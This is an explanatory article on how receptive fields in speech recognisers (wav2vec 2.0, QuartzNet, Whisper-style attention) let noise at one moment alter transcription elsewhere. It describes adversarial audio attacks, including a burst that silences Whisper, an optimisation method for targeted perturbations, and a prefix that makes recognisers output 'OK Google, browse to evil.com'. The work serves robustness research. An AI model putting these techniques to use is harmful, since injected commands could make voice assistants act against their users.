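# How the receptive field of speech models lets a disturbance at one moment change the output at another

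## Speech models, time steps and adversarial noise

Current automatic speech recognition systems use neural networks to turn recorded speech into text. The network predicts each piece of text from a stretch of audio, called its receptive field, that usually extends well beyond the sound of that piece. A wider receptive field tends to improve recognition, because neighbouring sounds and words narrow down what an unclear sound can be. It also means that a disturbance at one moment of a recording can change the text for another moment.

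A short burst of noise before a recording can stop Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, from transcribing the speech that follows. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second burst and placed it in front of recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook readings. Without the noise, the transcripts averaged about 18 words. With it, all eight Whisper models tested returned an empty transcript for more than 97% of the recordings, omitting even words spoken several seconds after the noise had ended. The noise did not overlap the speech, and a random segment in the same position had no such effect. The recordings that still produced transcripts were mostly long ones. For one of the medium-sized models, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the noise and about 18 fewer with it.

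### From samples to frames

Sound reaches a recogniser through the air of a room, which adds echoes and background noise, and then through a microphone, filters, an amplifier and a digital converter (Chen, Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). The converter outputs a list of numbers called samples, typically 16,000 for each second of sound. A single sample carries almost no information, so the recogniser condenses them into a much shorter sequence of frames, each a vector of numbers that describes a few hundredths of a second.

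The older way to make frames is to compute a spectrogram, a record of how much energy each frequency band holds in each short window of sound. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, used 80 bands and windows of 25 milliseconds, with a new window every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, each window holds 400 samples, and the stride, the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows, is 160 samples. Because the windows overlap, one sample contributes to two or three frames, so a disturbance spreads a little before it reaches any neural network.

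Other recognisers learn their features from the raw samples. Facebook AI's wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) passes the samples through seven convolutional layers. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of a few neighbouring inputs, using the same weights at every position. The last layer outputs one frame about every 20 milliseconds, and each frame depends on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds of sound.

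### From frames to text

An encoder then produces a new sequence of vectors, each of which also depends on the surrounding frames. It can do this with further convolutions or with a recurrent network, which carries a vector of stored values, its state, from one frame to the next. Most recent encoders use self-attention, in which each frame's output is a weighted average over frames, with weights computed from the frames themselves. A frame near the start of a recording can therefore strongly affect the output for a frame near the end. Networks built from such layers are called Transformers, and the one in wav2vec 2.0 applies attention to the entire sequence.

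The decoder, the last component, turns the encoder's vectors into text. With connectionist temporal classification (CTC), it assigns each frame a probability for every character and for a blank symbol. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks gives the transcript, so "h e l – l o", where the dash is a blank, becomes "hello". The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame sequences that reduce to it, and the probability of each sequence is the product of the probabilities at its frames. Once the encoder has finished, the choice at one frame therefore does not affect the choice at another.

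A transducer also moves through the frames in order, but it adds a small recurrent network whose state depends on the symbols already written. An attention decoder writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It bases each token on a weighted average of all the encoder's frames and on every token written so far, and it stops when it produces a special end-of-text token. Whisper has this type of decoder. Raina and colleagues chose their noise to make the end-of-text token the most probable first output, so the transcripts came back empty. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) describes some newer systems in which a large language model serves as the decoder.

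Transducers and attention decoders can carry an early error into later text. A CTC decoder cannot do so at the output, though the encoder may still connect distant frames.

### Receptive field and influence

Let x_1, …, x_T be the input time steps and y_t the output at time t. The receptive field of y_t is the set of time steps τ for which some change to x_τ can change y_t. The architecture fixes this set before training. The set also depends on whether the input time steps are audio samples or frames, because a receptive field measured in frames leaves out the spread introduced when samples are combined into frames.

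Membership in the set is a yes-or-no matter. For the strength of the connection, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, define the influence of x_τ on y_t as the size of the derivative:

s(t, τ) = ‖∂y_t / ∂x_τ‖

Since x_τ and y_t are usually vectors, the derivative is a matrix, and its size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A convolution over single numbers shows both ideas at work:

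y_t = 0.25 x_(t−1) + 0.5 x_t + 0.25 x_(t+1)

The receptive field of y_10 contains time steps 9, 10 and 11. Their influences are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and no other time step has any influence.

A disturbance can influence an output only if it falls within that output's receptive field. The size of the influence depends on the trained weights and the recording, and it can be too small to matter in practice. Meng and colleagues therefore distinguish the context a model has by design from its effective context, the part that noticeably affects a trained model's output on real speech.

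The influences form a table with one row for each output and one column for each input. A row shows which inputs affect one output, and a column shows which outputs one input affects. In the convolution above, both cover the same time steps, since output 10 depends on inputs 9 to 11 and input 10 affects outputs 9 to 11. They differ in a model that uses only current and past audio. If y_t = 0.5 x_(t−1) + 0.5 x_t, output 10 depends on inputs 9 and 10, while input 10 affects outputs 10 and 11. The receptive field therefore extends backwards in time, but a disturbance affects current and later outputs. An engineer could use a row to find how much audio a model needs for one word, and an attacker who controls one second of noise could use the columns for that second to find which outputs the noise can change. With full self-attention, any input can affect any output, so no entry in the table has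 to be zero.

### Counting errors and measuring noise

Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100%. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the correct text was "i really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said", which has 13 words. Under attack, a recogniser with an attention decoder returned 22 words, only six of which matched. The shortest correction takes seven substitutions and nine insertions, so the WER is 16/13, or 123%. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, since every word is a deletion, so a garbled transcript can score worse than an empty one. WER also doesn't record where in the utterance the errors fall, so it can't show how far a disturbance reaches.

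The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech x with that of the added noise δ, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) limits its attacks to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, at which the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise and, on average, ten times its amplitude. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) sets the limit at 30 dB, at which the speech has 1,000 times the energy of the noise.

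These figures depend on which stretch of audio is used to calculate them. Suppose that noise fills one second of a ten-second recording of even loudness, at 20 dB relative to that second. Measured against the whole recording, the same noise is at 30 dB. Xie and colleagues measure it against the segment they disturb, which is the stricter choice for short bursts. Neither measurement shows whether a person would notice the noise, because loud speech masks some sounds but not others.

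### Localised and full-length perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the audio, chosen by optimisation to make the model err. As The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* explained in 2018, the attacker adapts the ordinary training procedure, adjusting the audio instead of the model until a wrong answer becomes likely rather than the right one.

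An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error in the transcript, even a harmless one such as "I am" for "I'm". A targeted attack must produce a specific text that the attacker chose, such as an order to call the emergency services, which is much harder and more dangerous.

Attacks also differ in how much of the recording they may alter. A localised perturbation is confined to one short stretch, while a full-length perturbation may alter every sample. Noise placed before the speech, as in the Whisper case, is localised, and it gives the clearest evidence of an effect across time because it leaves the speech samples unchanged. Besides silencing a recogniser, such noise can make it output a sentence the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues used about one second of noise to replace whatever the speaker had said with "OK Google, browse to evil.com". This worked on 84% to nearly 100% of LibriSpeech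 test recordings, depending on the model. All eight models in that experiment generate text token by token, and the published results include no such replacement for a CTC model.

Evidence from noise that overlaps the speech is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues confined their noise to a three-second window, and at their strongest setting the WER of wav2vec 2.0 rose from about 2% to 35.6%. White noise at the same SNR changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so the harm came from the noise's shape, not its loudness. But LibriSpeech test utterances last 7.4 seconds on average, according to Meng and colleagues, so the window covers about 40% of an utterance of that length. The reported WER does not separate errors inside the window from errors outside it, so most of the wrong words may have coincided with the noise.

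Cutting a recording into pieces can be a useful defence against a localised perturbation, because if the recogniser processes each piece independently, the perturbation can spoil only the pieces it overlaps. A full-length perturbation adds noise to every piece, and cutting the recording removes none of it.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

The best-known full-length targeted attack is in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The strongest earlier targeted method could only make a model output phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner aimed to make a model transcribe any recording as any phrase they chose. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which converts audio into 50 frames a second and passes them through a recurrent network with CTC output. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the model.

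In simplified form, their method looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, target phrase), with the loudness of δ below a set limit.

The first term keeps the noise weak. The second falls as the target phrase becomes more probable, and the constant c sets the balance between them. After each success, the attacker lowers the limit and starts again from the last solution, until no solution remains. At each step, the attacker computes derivatives of the CTC loss back through the network and the frames to every sample, and adjusts the whole clip at once. Earlier work on hidden voice commands built its audio one frame at a time.

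Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, and added noise to make each one transcribe as ten different wrong phrases, one at a time. Every attempt succeeded, with a mean noise level of −31 dB and a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. These figures compare the largest sample of the noise with the largest sample of the speech, so they are not SNRs. At −31 dB, the noise peak is about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech peak. A single click and a continuous hiss with equal peaks would have the same level. A refined loss function lowered the mean to −38 dB, but the result was reliable only against greedy decoding, the simplest way of reading text off the CTC probabilities.

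The attack could make DeepSpeech output 50 characters a second, one for every frame, with noise at a mean of −18 dB. This shows how sensitive the model is, but it provides little evidence that noise at one moment changes the output at another, since the noise is present at every moment and each new character may result entirely from the noise in its own frame.

Carlini and Wagner also tried a shortcut, taking a single step in the direction given by the derivatives at the original audio. The loss dropped at first, then levelled off well short of producing the target phrase. Influence is also a derivative, so it too describes very small changes exactly and larger ones only roughly.

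The perturbations stopped working when a loudspeaker played them and a microphone recorded the result. The original paper described them as nearly inaudible, but a year later Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily identify the noise in the targeted attacks of the time. Carlini was an author of both papers, so the later judgement is the one to trust. Qin and colleagues hid their own noise beneath louder sounds in the speech and checked the result with human listeners. It remains difficult to make perturbations that work through the air and also stay hidden. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports success through a loudspeaker, but listeners still perceived the perturbations as noise.

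## How far a convolutional stack sees

A single convolution connects only nearby time steps, but stacking layers extends this range because each later layer combines outputs that already depend on several inputs. How far the range extends depends on each layer's stride s, kernel size k and dilation d. The kernel size is the number of inputs that go into one output. The dilation is the spacing of those inputs, so a layer with d = 1 uses adjacent inputs and a layer with d = 2 uses every other one.

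### The recursion

Let r_l be the length of the input stretch that can affect one output of layer l, and let the jump j_l be the distance between neighbouring outputs of that layer. Both are in steps of the original input, which may be audio samples or spectrogram frames. Before any layer, each time step depends only on itself and lies one step from the next, so r_0 = j_0 = 1. Each layer then changes the two numbers as follows:

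j_l = j_(l−1) · s_l

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · d_l · j_(l−1)

Moving one output along in layer l means moving s_l outputs along in the layer below. Each of those moves covers j_(l−1) input steps, so the jump is j_l = s_l · j_(l−1). The receptive field spans the input steps covered by the k_l values in one window. The earliest value covers r_(l−1) steps. Each of the other k_l − 1 values begins d_l · j_(l−1) steps after the one before it and lengthens the receptive field by that amount, so r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · d_l · j_(l−1).

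A layer's stride multiplies the number of steps each later layer adds to the receptive field, but does not change the receptive field of the layer itself. Two layers with kernel size 3 and stride 1 have a receptive field of 5 steps. If the lower layer has stride 2, the upper one adds 4 steps instead of 2, and the total is 7.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, run the calculation in the other direction, from one final output back to the input. At each layer they multiply the current count by the stride and add k − s. They also solve the recursion, which gives the receptive field as a single sum over the layers (here with dilation included):

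r_L = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · d_l · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

When every stride and dilation is 1, the receptive field grows linearly with depth, so ten layers of kernel size 3 cover 21 steps. If the dilation doubles from layer to layer, starting at 1, the same ten layers cover 2,047 steps with no more weights.

### Dilation, padding and causal convolution

A dilated layer skips some of the inputs within its window. *Deformable TDNN with adaptive receptive fields for speech recognition* (An, Zhang and Ou, 2021) gives the example of a layer with kernel size 3 and dilation 2, which computes its output at time t from the inputs at t − 2, t and t + 2. The window spans five time steps, but changing the input at t − 1 or t + 1 does not affect that output. The recursion counts the whole span, so r is larger than the number of inputs in the true receptive field unless other layers fill the gaps, as they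 usually do.

Padding means adding values, usually zeros, at the ends of a sequence so that the kernel fits over the first and last time steps. It moves the receptive field relative to the output without changing r. If every layer has an odd kernel size and equal padding on both sides, just enough to keep the windows centred, each output depends on (r − 1)/2 steps before its own position and as many after it. Near the ends of a recording, part of this range falls on the padding and contains no audio.

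A causal convolution has all its padding, (k − 1) · d zeros, at the beginning. A stack of such layers computes each output from the current time step and the r − 1 steps before it. This suits live transcription because no output depends on later audio. Earlier outputs are also unaffected by a disturbance, but causality alone does not reduce the number of outputs a disturbance can change, because the receptive field is as long as with centred windows.

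An and colleagues tested how much a recogniser can come to depend on later audio. Their deformable network adds a small convolution that computes from the audio how far to shift each position in a window, so the positions are not fixed in advance and the recursion does not apply to them. To limit the delay, they cancelled every forward shift, which left only the later audio that an ordinary convolution would use. When they did this only at test time, the WER on a set of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* rose from 2.50% to 4.38%, because the network had come to depend on the extra audio. When they trained the network under the same restriction, it learned to do almost as well without that audio, with a WER of 2.60%.

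### The wav2vec 2.0 feature encoder

The seven convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0's feature encoder use no dilation. The recursion below uses Baevski and colleagues' kernel sizes and strides, with all lengths in samples.

| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Added to the receptive field | Receptive field | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 20 | 10 |
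| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 20 = 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 40 = 80 | 160 | 80 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 × 80 = 80 | 240 | 160 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 × 160 = 160 | 400 | 320 |

The last row, 400 and 320 samples, matches the 25 and 20 milliseconds in the paper. Counting backward, one final frame depends on 2 outputs of the sixth layer, 4 of the fifth, 9 of the fourth, 19 of the third, 39 of the second and 79 of the first, and those 79 depend on the same total of 5 × 79 + 5 = 400 samples.

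Baevski and colleagues report 49 frames a second, although a jump of 20 milliseconds should give 50. The difference is consistent with a stack without padding, because one second of audio has room for only 49 complete windows of 400 samples placed 320 samples apart.

Neighbouring frames share only 80 samples, or 5 milliseconds of sound, so the feature encoder's convolutions keep a disturbance almost where it occurred. Before the Transformer's attention layers, however, wav2vec 2.0 applies one more convolution, with a kernel size of 128 frames, to supply information about relative position. In the recursion, this layer adds 127 × 320 = 40,640 samples, which increases the receptive field from 400 to 41,040 samples, or nearly 2.6 seconds. The field becomes about a hundred times longer because the kernel is wide and the jump between its input frames is large. Both figures cover only the convolutions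 and exclude the normalization of the waveform, which can connect more distant samples.

### How many outputs a burst can touch

For someone who controls a short stretch of the audio, the useful number is the count of outputs whose receptive fields overlap that stretch. Suppose the burst is p input steps long. An output escapes it only if its receptive field ends before the burst begins or starts after the burst ends. The receptive fields that do overlap must therefore start within a range of p + r − 1 consecutive positions, from r − 1 steps before the burst's first step to its last step. Starting points lie j steps apart, so the range contains at most

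⌈(p + r − 1) / j⌉

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, use the same formula for image classifiers, with the width of an altered patch in place of the length of a burst.

In the wav2vec 2.0 feature encoder, one altered sample affects at most ⌈400/320⌉ = 2 frames. A 100-millisecond burst has 1,600 samples and affects 6 or 7 frames, depending on where it falls, with the maximum given by ⌈1,999/320⌉ = 7. Five frames span 100 milliseconds, so the burst spreads very little. After the positional convolution, the limits rise to 129 frames for the single sample and 134 for the burst. The burst's length now hardly matters because the 2.6-second receptive field accounts for nearly all of these frames.

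The formula holds however loud or carefully optimised the burst is, which is why some defences with mathematical guarantees use it. But it gives a maximum. Fewer outputs may change because outputs near the end of a recording are missing, dilation leaves gaps, or an overlap has too little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence in these networks tends to follow a bell shape, with most of it near the centre of the receptive field.

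### QuartzNet's receptive field of 80 seconds

QuartzNet is a speech recogniser that is convolutional from the spectrogram to the CTC output, with no attention or recurrent layers. Kriman, Kuchaiev and colleagues (2019), in *QuartzNet*, aimed for high accuracy with a small model, and their largest version, QuartzNet 15x5, has 18.9 million weights. The "15x5" refers to its 15 middle blocks, each with five convolutional modules. One convolution before the blocks and three after them bring the total to 79 layers. The first layer has stride 2, so the jump stays at 2 spectrogram frames from there on.

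The following calculation uses the published layer table and is in spectrogram frames. B1 to B5 are groups of three identical blocks, with 15 convolutions in each group.

| Layers | Convolutions | Kernel size | Added to the receptive field | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 33 | 32 × 1 = 32 | 33 |
| B1 | 15 | 33 | 15 × 32 × 2 = 960 | 993 |
| B2 | 15 | 39 | 15 × 38 × 2 = 1,140 | 2,133 |
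| B3 | 15 | 51 | 15 × 50 × 2 = 1,500 | 3,633 |
| B4 | 15 | 63 | 15 × 62 × 2 = 1,860 | 5,493 |
| B5 | 15 | 75 | 15 × 74 × 2 = 2,220 | 7,713 |
| C2 | 1 | 87, dilation 2 | 86 × 2 × 2 = 344 | 8,057 |
| C3 and C4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8,057 |

The sources disagree about which layer is dilated. Kriman and colleagues write that the last layer, C4, has dilation 2. But C4 has a kernel size of 1, so there is only one input and dilation has no effect. The example configuration in *NeMo ASR Configuration Files*, NVIDIA's documentation for the toolkit in which the company released the model, puts the dilation on the layer with kernel size 87. That is very probably the intended design, and the table follows it. A literal reading of the paper gives 7,885 frames, about 2% fewer than the table.

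At the usual spacing of 10 milliseconds, 8,057 spectrogram frames last about 80.6 seconds. With centred windows, each output depends on about 40 seconds of input on either side. The LibriSpeech test recordings last 7.4 seconds on average, and NVIDIA's example configuration leaves out training clips longer than 16.7 seconds. A typical recording therefore fits entirely within the receptive field of every output, and about nine tenths of that field falls on padding.

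One altered spectrogram frame can affect up to ⌈8,057/2⌉ = 4,029 outputs. A 7.4-second recording has only about 370 outputs, so the change can affect all of them.

QuartzNet's residual connections and separable convolutions do not reduce its receptive field. The residual connections carry values past some of the layers unchanged, so an output depends on the input along several paths. Araujo and colleagues show that the path with the largest receptive field determines the total, provided that the paths are aligned. Each separable convolution has a depthwise part, which combines K time steps within each channel (each entry of the frame's vector), and a pointwise part, which then combines the channels at a single time step. The depthwise part adds as much to the receptive field as an ordinary convolution of the same width, and the pointwise part adds nothing because its kernel size is 1.

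QuartzNet's kernels can be so wide because its convolutions are separable. An ordinary layer with kernel size K, c_in input channels and c_out output channels needs K · c_in · c_out weights, but a separable one needs only K · c_in + c_in · c_out. For K = 75 and 512 channels on both sides, that is about 300,000 weights instead of 19.7 million. Widening the kernel enlarges only the small first term, so Kriman and colleagues could use kernels roughly three times as wide as those of earlier convolutional recognisers.

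### Reach and accuracy

Kriman and colleagues also trained two shallower versions of QuartzNet on LibriSpeech. Applying the recursion to them suggests that QuartzNet does not need its 80-second receptive field.

| Version | Receptive field (frames) | At 10 ms per frame | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x5 | 2,937 | 29 s | 5.39% | 15.69% |
| 10x5 | 5,497 | 55 s | 4.14% | 12.33% |
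| 15x5 | 8,057 | 81 s | 3.98% | 11.58% |

The deeper versions make fewer errors, but the smallest version already covers more than 14 seconds on either side of each output. For recordings shorter than that, a longer receptive field adds only padding. The improvement on those recordings must come from something else, such as the additional layers and weights, or better use of audio that the smallest version's receptive field already covered.

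Some convolutional recognisers use far less context. The standard network that An and colleagues used as their baseline has seven layers, with kernel sizes 5, 5, 5, 3, 5, 5, 5, dilations 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 and a stride of 3 in the fourth layer. Its receptive field grows layer by layer from 5 frames to 13, 21, 23, 35, 47 and finally 71, or about 0.7 seconds at the same frame spacing. The input features include rates of change computed from neighbouring frames, which lengthens it slightly. Changing one frame can affect at most 24 outputs. On the *Wall Street Journal* test set, this network had a WER of 2.77%, against 3.12% for a self-attention encoder in the same system that could use the whole utterance. The short receptive field did not prevent good recognition here, though the training set was small, at 80 hours, and larger ones may favour attention.

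According to *Investigating End-to-End ASR Architectures for Long Form Audio Transcription* (2023), QuartzNet 2.0, a larger revision of QuartzNet, uses a kernel size of 7 in all its depthwise convolutions. In the original layout, this change alone would reduce the 75 middle layers' contribution to the receptive field from 7,680 frames (77 seconds) to 900 (9 seconds). Nine seconds is still longer than the average LibriSpeech test recording.

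A convolutional network can confine the effect of a disturbance to a few frames or let it reach the whole utterance, depending on the network's kernel sizes, strides, dilations and depth. The wav2vec 2.0 feature encoder and QuartzNet are both convolutional stacks, but their receptive fields differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

In image classifiers, a wide receptive field can help an attacker. Xiang and colleagues studied ResNet-50, a convolutional network in which each local feature depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the images it usually classifies. When they altered a patch covering 3% of each of 5,000 ImageNet images, the share of wrong predictions from individual local features rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network's final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the images. They attribute the attack's success partly to the large receptive field and partly to the averaging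 of local features, which lets a few extreme values dominate. These figures do not carry over to a speech recogniser with CTC output, which does not average its frames into a single answer, but a wide receptive field there also lets a local disturbance affect distant outputs.

### Convolution in current recognisers

Few leading speech recognisers are now purely convolutional. NVIDIA lists QuartzNet 15x5 in its model catalogue as a starting point for further training, but its 2026 documentation features newer model families. Two of the main ones, Parakeet and Canary, use the FastConformer encoder, a faster version of the Conformer, which combines self-attention with convolution. Parakeet pairs this encoder with a CTC or transducer-type decoder, and Canary uses an attention decoder.

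FastConformer first uses convolutions to shorten the spectrogram sequence eightfold, then applies nine-frame kernels inside its main blocks. If the spectrogram frames are 10 milliseconds apart, the shortened sequence has frames 80 milliseconds apart, so each kernel adds 8 × 80 = 640 milliseconds to the receptive field. Several blocks would together span many seconds even without their attention layers.

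For live transcription, NVIDIA's *Choosing a Model* recommends a streaming version of FastConformer that stores results from earlier audio and has an adjustable delay of between 80 milliseconds and one second. The delay limits how much later audio the model can use, but not how far back its receptive field extends. In wav2vec 2.0 and the offline Conformer models, convolution supplies or refines the frames, and self-attention connects each frame to the rest of the recording.

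## How self-attention connects every pair of time steps

A single self-attention layer can connect any two time steps in an utterance, even the first and the last, whereas a convolutional stack connects two time steps only if its kernels, strides and dilations span the distance between them.

### One attention head

An attention layer contains several heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different trained matrices. For a sequence of n frames x_1, …, x_n, one head computes

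y_t = Σ_τ a_tτ V x_τ

a_tτ = exp(e_tτ) / Σ_u exp(e_tu), where e_tτ = (Q x_t) · (K x_τ) / √d

Q, K and V are trained matrices. The vector Q x_t is the query of frame t, K x_τ is the key of frame τ, and V x_τ is the value of frame τ, which goes into the average. The score e_tτ is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax in the second formula turns the scores for frame t into positive weights that add up to 1.

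These formulas do not include the distance between t and τ. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that shuffling the input frames only shuffles the outputs in the same way. A convolution is local by construction, but an attention head favours nearby frames only if information in the frames about their position or content makes it do so.

### The derivative with respect to another frame

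Suppose a disturbance alters frame τ but not frame t. The output y_t then changes because both the value V x_τ and the score e_tτ change. The other scores for frame t stay the same, because each depends only on x_t and one other unaltered frame.

The first change contributes a_tτ V to the derivative. For the second, the softmax has the derivatives

∂a_tτ/∂e_tτ = a_tτ (1 − a_tτ), and ∂a_tu/∂e_tτ = −a_tτ a_tu for every other frame u.

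Raising one score increases that frame's weight and takes the difference from all the others, in proportion to what they had. Multiplying each of these derivatives by the matching value and adding them up gives

∂y_t/∂e_tτ = a_tτ (V x_τ − y_t)

The score itself changes with x_τ at the rate (Kᵀ Q x_t)ᵀ / √d. For τ different from t, the whole derivative is therefore

∂y_t/∂x_τ = a_tτ [ V + (V x_τ − y_t)(Kᵀ Q x_t)ᵀ / √d ]

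This agrees with the derivatives that Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, worked out for a full head.

The V inside the brackets gives the effect of changing the frame's content while its attention weight stays fixed. The other term gives the effect of the resulting change in that weight. A larger weight moves y_t towards V x_τ, and the effect is greatest when V x_τ is far from the current average.

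The two effects can oppose each other. Suppose the input has three single-number frames, x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0 and x_3 = 2, and Q, K, V and d all equal 1. For t = 1, the scores are 1, 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, and y_1 is about 1.575. The derivative of y_1 with respect to x_3 is 0.665 × (1 + 0.425) = 0.95. For x_2 it is 0.090 × (1 − 1.575) = −0.05. Increasing x_2 lowers y_1 because the frame gains weight while its value is still well below the weighted average.

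The influence s(t, τ), the size of this derivative, satisfies

s(t, τ) ≤ a_tτ ( ‖V‖ + ‖V x_τ − y_t‖ · ‖Kᵀ Q x_t‖ / √d )

A small attention weight means a small influence only if the factor in brackets is moderate. Researchers often plot maps of attention weights to show what a model uses, but these maps leave that factor out.

### Why no pair is disconnected

The exponential function is always positive, so a softmax weight is never exactly zero. A computer can round a weight to zero (in 32-bit arithmetic, when a frame's score is about 104 below the highest one), but the frame stays in the receptive field because a change that raises its score enough makes the weight nonzero again. Except with degenerate matrices such as V = 0, the receptive field of every output of one full self-attention layer is the entire input.

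More layers cannot extend this reach, but they multiply the routes. Through two layers, frame τ can affect frame t by way of any frame u, and the derivative is a sum over all of them:

∂z_t/∂x_τ = Σ_u (∂z_t/∂y_u)(∂y_u/∂x_τ)

where z is the output of the second layer. A disturbance that receives little weight from frame t in the first layer can still reach it through a third frame that both layers connect strongly. The contributions can also cancel. Residual connections carry each frame forward at its own position and create no new connection between frames.

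### How a small weight becomes a large one

Consider a head with 1,500 frames, the number in Whisper's encoder, and let all the scores for frame t be equal. Each weight is 1/1,500, or about 0.00067. Now raise one frame's score by Δ and leave the others alone. Its weight becomes

e^Δ / (e^Δ + 1,499)

The derivative at the starting point predicts a straight line, with the weight growing by about 0.00067 for each unit of score.

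| Rise in score | Weight predicted by the derivative | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.94 |

A rise of 8 increases the frame's weight in the average from 1/1,500 to two thirds, about 125 times the increase the derivative predicts. The other 1,499 frames share the remaining third. y_t loses most of its original content, even though the audio of frame t did not change.

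Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* why the starting point is so misleading. They bound the softmax's largest stretching factor, the largest ratio of the change in the weights to a small change in the scores, by a₁(1 − a₁ + a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two largest weights. This bound is close to zero when the weights are spread evenly over many frames or when one frame has nearly all the weight. It peaks at 1/2, when two frames have half each. In the example, the factor is 0.00067 at the start and about 0.22 once the altered frame has two thirds of the weight. An attacker who follows the derivatives therefore starts where changing the scores barely changes the weights, but the effect grows with every step. A defender who measures influence on clean speech sees only the small initial effect.

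The example assumes that no other frame already stands out. If one frame already had a score 8 above the rest, a second frame raised to the same score would get a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.67, and the first frame would also have a weight of 0.40. The example also covers only one query in one head, and other heads may give the altered frame little weight.

The largest assumption is that the disturbance can raise the score by 8. The score changes by (Kᵀ Q x_t) · Δx / √d, so the change to the frame must have a length of at least 8√d / ‖Kᵀ Q x_t‖, and this minimum is enough only if the change points in the direction of Kᵀ Q x_t. Whether a quiet sound can cause that change depends on the layers before the attention. The range of possible scores is probably wide enough. Castin and colleagues' estimates for BERT and GPT-2, two older text models, imply that vectors of ordinary length can have scores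 more than 100 apart, but they did not measure speech models.

When a disturbance covers several frames, each frame's score can rise less and the disturbance will still receive a large share of the attention weight. The 0.64-second burst that Raina and colleagues used against Whisper lasts as long as 32 encoder frames. If all 32 scores rise by only 4.5 above 1,468 equal ones, the burst receives 66% of the weight. In a model that does not pad short recordings, a disturbance can also dominate them more easily. At 50 frames a second, a 7.4-second recording has 370 frames, and one frame whose score rises by 8 gets a weight of 0.89.

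One altered frame can change many outputs at once, provided their queries share a direction. Castin and colleagues find that attention is close to its most sensitive in one such case, when a fixed fraction of the other frames attend mainly to a single frame. A change in that frame's value then changes each of their outputs.

### Can anything limit the size of the effect?

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed constant L times the change in its input. A convolution has such a constant, which depends only on its weights. If attention had a small constant, an engineer could guarantee that quiet noise has a small effect even though all frames are connected.

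Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no upper limit on how much its output can change per unit change in its input. Their proof sets one frame x_t to zero, which makes its query zero and all its scores equal, so the output y_t is the plain average of the values. A small change to x_t then shifts weight towards some frames and away from others, and the more the frames differ, the faster the weight shifts. When frames are single numbers and Q, K, V and d equal 1, the derivative of y_t with respect to x_t is 1/n plus the variance of the frames. If half the frames are near 10 and half near −10, the derivative is about 100, and it grows without limit as the frames move further apart.

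This argument concerns a frame's effect on its own output, but the derivative of that output with respect to another frame can also grow without limit. Suppose each frame consists of two numbers, where the first is used to compute the scores and the second is the value. If the first number is 1 in every frame, all the weights are 1/n. The derivative of y_t with respect to the first number of frame τ is (v_τ − y_t)/n, where v_τ is that frame's second number. This derivative grows linearly with v_τ.

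In a real Transformer the frames cannot be arbitrarily large, since layer normalization rescales each frame to a size that depends on trained parameters. On inputs of limited size, attention does have a Lipschitz constant. If no frame is longer than R, Castin and colleagues show that the constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ ( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )^(1/2), where A = KᵀQ/√d

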